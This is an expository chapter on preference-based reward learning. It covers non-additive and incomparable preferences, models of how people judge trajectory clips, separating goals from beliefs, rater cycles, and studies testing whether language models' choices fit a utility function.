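The preferences of the owner with two plants violate additivity. Watering the large plant (a) is worth 2 to her and watering the small one (b) is worth 1, but watering either plant a second time adds nothing. Suppose her answers reflect these utilities, with errors exactly as random as the model assumes. Let d be the fitted reward for a minus the fitted reward for b.

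| Comparison | Her utilities | How often she picks the first | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a then a" or "a then b" | 2 and 3 | 27% | d |
| "a then b" or "b then b" | 3 and 1 | 88% | d |
| "a then a" or "b then b" | 2 and 1 | 73% | 2d |

If the designer asks all three questions equally often, the best fit is d ≈ 0.43. The robot then waters the large plant twice, although the owner would prefer that it water each plant once. If the designer asks the first question four times as often as each of the others, d becomes negative and the robot waters the small plant twice, which is the owner's least favourite option. More answers make these estimates more precise but don't fix the problem, because in a plain sum "a then b" always lies halfway between the other two options and so can never score higher than both.

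The designer can detect this mistake by comparing the model's predictions with the owner's answers. With d at 0.43, the model predicts that the owner picks "a then a" over "a then b" 61% of the time, but she picks it only 27% of the time.

### People who decline to choose

Assuming one ranking also means assuming completeness. If a person says that neither clip is better but that they aren't equal, designers commonly discard the answer. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) keep such answers. They allow four responses (first, second, equal, incomparable) and give each clip several utilities, one per objective.

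With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the differences in utility between the clips. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

- "first" scores (δ₁ + δ₂)/2, and "second" scores minus that;
- "equal" scores a constant α;
- "incomparable" scores γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β, so it becomes more likely as the objectives disagree more.

Here γ is the sensitivity to conflict, not a discount factor. In an earlier section, the damp parcel that arrives on time had utilities of 8 and 4, and the dry parcel that arrives an hour late had utilities of 4 and 8. With α and γ at 1 and β at 0, the model assigns "incomparable" a probability of 98%. If the dry parcel comes ten minutes earlier, the probability is still 98%, so the model passes the small-improvement test.

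Fitting this model is harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a convex loss, so a program that improves its fit step by step may get stuck at a poor fit. The designer must also know the number of objectives in advance.

### What happens after the clip ends

Even someone with additive preferences may not judge a clip by its summed reward, because a clip usually stops before the task is over. For example, people will probably prefer a chess clip in which the player captures a queen, even if they care only about who wins. A reward function fitted on the assumption that they compare summed rewards would then reward capturing queens for its own sake.

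W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge clips by regret, which is how much expected return each action gives up compared with the best available action. Marklund and Van Roy use the negative of regret, the cumulative advantage, so that higher is better. They also propose a third reading, the bootstrapped return, which is the reward during the clip plus the future reward the person expects from where the clip ends.

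In the parcel building, each move gives a reward of -1, unloading gives 10, and rewards are not discounted. If the robot acts optimally, its total reward is 8 starting from the depot, 9 from the landing, 8 from the basement and 10 from the office. Suppose the robot can also walk back down from the landing to the depot.

| One-step clip | Summed reward | Cumulative advantage | Bootstrapped return |
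|---|---|---|---|
| stairs to the landing | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| lift, opens at the office | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| lift, opens in the basement | −1 | 0 | 7 |
| landing back to the depot | −1 | −2 | 7 |

Summed reward is the same for all of these clips. Cumulative advantage penalizes the pointless walk down but not the unlucky lift ride, because taking the lift was as good a decision as taking the stairs. The bootstrapped return is the same for the walk down and the lift ride, since it depends only on the reward so far and where the robot ends up.

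The last two readings are closely related. If chance plays no part, an action's advantage is its reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Adding these up over a clip cancels the intermediate values:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\big)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_T)-V^*(s_0)$$

Here V* is the value of a state under the best behaviour, and Q* is the value of taking a particular action first and following the best behaviour afterwards. The readings therefore agree for two clips that start in the same state whenever nothing is random and the person's estimates of future reward are correct.

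Marklund and Van Roy cite some evidence that people consider the future when they compare trajectories. Christiano and colleagues found that rewards fitted under the summed-reward model tended to reflect rewards that came later, as one would expect if people made their comparisons this way.

A learner that uses the wrong reading can rank two actions in the wrong order. In an example by Marklund and Van Roy, action a earns 0 and action a′ earns 0.5 in the same state. In one clip, action a leads to a state the person values at 1, and in another, action a′ leads to a state they value at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the person picks the first clip 82% of the time. If this pair is common enough in the data, a learner that assumes the person compares summed rewards will rank a above a′. The result depends on which pairs the designer shows, as it did with the plants.

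### Separating goals from beliefs

A person's estimate of the future depends on their beliefs about the world. Suppose the owner wrongly thinks the ramp out of the basement is blocked. She will dislike every clip that ends in the basement, and a learner that ignores her beliefs may infer that she dislikes basements.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that one can separate the two under certain conditions. Their first axiom is that some Markov reward represents the person's preferences over lotteries of endless trajectories. Their second is that the person imagines some way in which things continue after a clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the endless lottery that starts with it. It follows that:

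1. some reward r and value function V reproduce all the person's choices between clips by their bootstrapped returns;
2. in any such pair, r ranks the endless lotteries as the person does, even if their beliefs are wrong.

The proof constructs one such pair by subtracting the person's expected long-run average reward per step from every reward. This average is the only part of the new reward that depends on beliefs. In an endless task, subtracting it changes the reward of every trajectory by the same amount at each step, so the ranking stays the same. The person's other beliefs affect only V.

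The first axiom assumes that a suitable reward exists, so the theorem is about finding it. The theorem also requires the imagined future to settle into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts, so it doesn't cover an owner who thinks one clip leaves the robot permanently wrecked and another leaves it permanently working.

A designer can separate r from V more quickly by showing clips that end in the same place. In the parcel building, one clip can show the robot taking the stairs to the landing, and another can show it reaching the landing through the basement. The value of the landing then cancels, and the owner's choice depends only on what happened on the way. However, a clip can also change the owner's beliefs. For example, a clip of the robot climbing the ramp shows her that the ramp is open. Marklund and Van Roy leave this complication to future work.

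They tested their method on two simulated people who want a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believes that the robot can leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so values all the corners highly. The method recovered the same reward from both, with an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons. Clips that ended in the same state made learning faster. The simulated people chose exactly as the fitted model assumes, so the experiment doesn't test whether real people do.

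The next table summarizes what Marklund and Van Roy conclude about a learner with unlimited data. In the middle row, the learner also knows how the environment really works.

| How people judge clips | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| summed reward | recovers the goal | may fail | recovers the goal |
| cumulative advantage | only if beliefs are correct | only if beliefs are correct | only if beliefs are correct |
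| bootstrapped return | may fail | may fail | recovers the goal |

The safest assumption is that people compare trajectories by bootstrapped return, because it includes summed reward as the case where V, the value of the final state, is 0. The assumption still fails for people who both judge decisions by regret and misunderstand the environment.

The learner can have false beliefs too. If the landing and the basement look the same on camera, a reward based on the image has to be the same for both, even if the owner dislikes only one of them. The learner can instead work out the robot's probable location from its path. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) bounds the error in a reward learned this way. More comparisons shrink one part of the error but don't remove another, which comes from the learner's inaccurate model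 of the environment. The guarantee needs a lot of randomness in the environment, so that an early mistake about the location fades, and stairs that always lead to the landing don't provide that randomness.

### A study of beliefs about the agent

People also form beliefs about the agent's skill. Suppose a clip shows a car taking a quick road along a cliff edge. Whether that is better than taking a slower road inland depends on whether the trained car can stay on the cliff road. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) models these beliefs by replacing the best possible policy in the regret reading with the policy the person expects the agent to follow.

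They first simulated people with different expectations in a small grid with cliffs. A trained agent that moved at random half the time had an average return of −7.36 when the simulated people expected that much randomness, and −8.45 when they expected none. An agent that never moved at random averaged 7.92 when people expected no randomness, and 3.47 when they expected half its moves to be random. But when 10% of the agent's moves were random, it did better if people expected no randomness (3.11) than if they expected the right amount (1.47).

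In the study with real people, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. The analysis used only the answers in which participants reported extremely high confidence.

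The groups differed overall (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash has the stronger preference for cautious driving 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for good driving).

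So what people watch beforehand can change the preferences they report. It is less clear that beliefs about the car caused the change. GPT-4 rated participants' descriptions of the car's skills as less favourable when they had seen the crash, but watching a crash might also make people care more about safety in general. The results could reflect a change in what participants believed about the car or in what they wanted.

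Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative examples of what the agent can currently do before asking for comparisons. This would help a learner that takes the answers at face value. It would matter less if the learner estimated people's beliefs separately and did so correctly.

### Splitting a response's score into tokens

For a language model, each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the text. People usually compare whole responses, so the fitted reward is one score per response. If the state is the full text so far, one can always turn that score into a Markov reward for each token. This is the history-dependent reward from the vNM section, except that here the state contains the whole history.

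As before, the reward for a step is the change in value it causes, so the rewards add up to the response's score. But people have scored only finished responses, so the designer can give unfinished ones any values, as long as the empty response has a value of 0. Suppose there are four possible responses of two words each.

| Response | Score | All the reward at the end | Reward spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
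| very good | 4 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| not bad | 3 | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| not good | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| very bad | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

Giving each word the same reward in every context couldn't produce these scores. The first two responses together contain the same four words as the last two, but their scores add up to 7 instead of 0.

Both splits in the table give every response the right total, and so do infinitely many others, so we can't tell from comparisons of whole responses which word made a response good. Without a discount, the choice of split doesn't change which responses are best, though it can affect how quickly a program learns. With a discount of 0.9, "very good" would have a return of 3.6 under the first split and 3.8 under the second.

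### Raters who disagree

The split assumes that each response has a score. When several people rate responses, their combined answers may not fit any set of scores. Suppose one rater ranks three responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and a third ranks them 3, 1, 2. Each ranking is consistent, but two thirds of the raters prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1, and no set of scores can fit that cycle.

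Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study what happens when a neural network has to score such responses. The network first converts each prompt and response into a list of features, φ, and then converts the features into a score. Two responses with the same features always get the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that the network's avoidable prediction error has exactly two parts:

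$$\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L^*=\underbrace{E\big[D(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{E\big[D(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,F(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers one response to another, and $\tilde p_\phi$ is the average of that probability over all pairs that the network represents identically. F(Δr) is the logistic model's prediction, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability is from another. The embedding loss comes from responses that the features don't distinguish, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no scores can match.

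In the example with three responses, features that distinguish all three have no embedding loss. The best scores are then all equal, and the agreement cost is about 0.057 for each pair of different responses. If the features don't distinguish response 1 from response 3, every $\tilde p_\phi$ is ½. The agreement cost is then 0, but the embedding loss is 0.057.

Dong and colleagues prove that adding features never increases a measure of the embedding error and never decreases a lower bound on the frequency of cycles. They conclude that an intermediate number of features may be best. In their experiments on simulated data and on human ratings of jokes and sushi, an intermediate number often gave the lowest total error.

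However, adding features can't increase the sum of the two parts if the network can compute any score from its features and finds the best one, because it can still compute every score it could before. In the example, the total is 0.057 either way. If an intermediate size is best, there must be some other cause, such as limited data, imperfect fitting or restrictions on the scores. The theorem does establish that no set of features can remove the error that comes from cycles.

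The same decomposition applies to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward. Dong and colleagues also show that repeatedly refitting the features and the reward while shifting towards higher-scoring responses does not necessarily reduce either kind of error. The process can stop only when all the remaining responses have the same score. They call this outcome degenerate, but it would also occur if training had kept only the best responses.

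### Do language models' own choices fit a utility?

Researchers have also put such questions to language models, to find out whether the models' answers fit a utility. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each question described two states of the world and asked which one the model would prefer, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". To each model's answers they fitted a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ² for every outcome x:

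$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\big((\mu_x-\mu_y)/s\big),\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has much the same shape as the logistic function.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had fewer circular preferences. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, which they treat as a sign of completeness. This is weak evidence, because a model that can answer only "A" or "B" has no way to indicate that it can't compare the two.

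These tests cover transitivity and completeness among sure outcomes. The outcomes are single states of the world, not trajectories, so the tests can't show whether the models' preferences satisfy memorylessness or fit a Markov reward. Testing independence and continuity requires lotteries. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out tests of all four vNM axioms for language models, using lotteries over a finite set of outcomes.

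*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports few cycles. Llama 3.1 (70B) and OpenAI's frontier models score a perfect 1.000 on transitivity, and even the lowest-scoring model, Qwen 3 (8B), reaches 0.957. All the models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option shouldn't change how someone chooses between the first two. This condition is different from the vNM independence axiom.

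A model may answer the same question differently at different times, but *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that this alone doesn't make it irrational. It may have one ranking and make errors, or switch between several rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue for several rankings. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

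Chawla and colleagues tested whether the models' choices fit a single ranking with independent, identically distributed errors. Under any such ranking, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models violated this significantly, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the answers better.

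The test doesn't rule out the utility that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because they allow each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and −1, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The formula gives a 92% chance of picking A over B and 63% for B over C, but only 74% for A over C. That violates the property even though the means give a single ranking. A full circle like GPT-OSS's is stronger evidence against such a utility if it persists over many repetitions, since no choice of variances can produce it.

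Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models contain plural preferences, perhaps because they learn from many authors with different values. But the mixture for OLMo 3 (7B) had the equivalent of 4.86 equally weighted rankings of cities by population, even though only one ranking is correct and it doesn't depend on values. Several rankings may therefore also reflect different ways of guessing.

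#### Does the utility affect anything else?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting procedure with seven models and then tested whether the utilities predict other behaviour. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved among particular religions, nationalities and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the held-out choices.

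They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other language models judged the texts without seeing the promises.

| Comparison | First version judged better | Clear effect in the expected direction |
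|---|---|---|
| preferred or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| urged to do well or not | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The 28 cases pair each of seven models with each of four tasks. The models could write better when urged to, so they had room to improve. Promising to fund something harmful made the texts worse than promising nothing (the texts written under the harmful promise won 40.5% of the time), so the models didn't simply ignore the consequences.

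The models may not believe that a sponsor will really pay, so they could prefer an outcome and still see no reason to work for it. Harmful promises lead them to write worse texts, which counts against this explanation, although that might instead be because developers train them to avoid helping with harmful causes. On either explanation, the fitted utility predicts the models' answers to more questions of the same kind, but not how well they write.

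### Three different failures

When a learned reward doesn't work, the cause may be that no reward fits the preferences, as with the two plants and the raters whose majority preferences formed a cycle. The sign is a prediction error that remains however many answers the designer collects. Recording which plants are already wet would solve the owner's problem, but memory wouldn't help with the raters, because their cycle is between whole responses. The designer would have to fit a separate reward to each rater or decide whose preferences count for more.

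In other cases, several rewards fit every answer but lead to different behaviour. Suppose all the clips of the parcel robot have the same number of steps. Adding 2 to the reward for every step then changes both sums in each comparison equally, so the owner's answers fit the new reward as well as the old one. But each move now has a reward of 1 instead of -1, so a robot that maximizes the undiscounted total will walk up and down the stairs for ever and never deliver the parcel. More clips of the same length won't help, but a few comparisons between short and long clips will, provided the owner judges them by summed reward.

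The writing experiment shows a different kind of failure, in which a utility fitted the models' choices and predicted new ones but didn't explain their behaviour in another setting. To detect this, researchers have to change what is at stake while the model is doing something else, and check whether its behaviour changes as the utility predicts. More questions of the same kind can't reveal the failure, nor can a better formula for the choices. Even if a utility passes this test, other rewards may fit the behaviour too, since a reward that can depend on the whole past can be chosen to fit any single course of behaviour.
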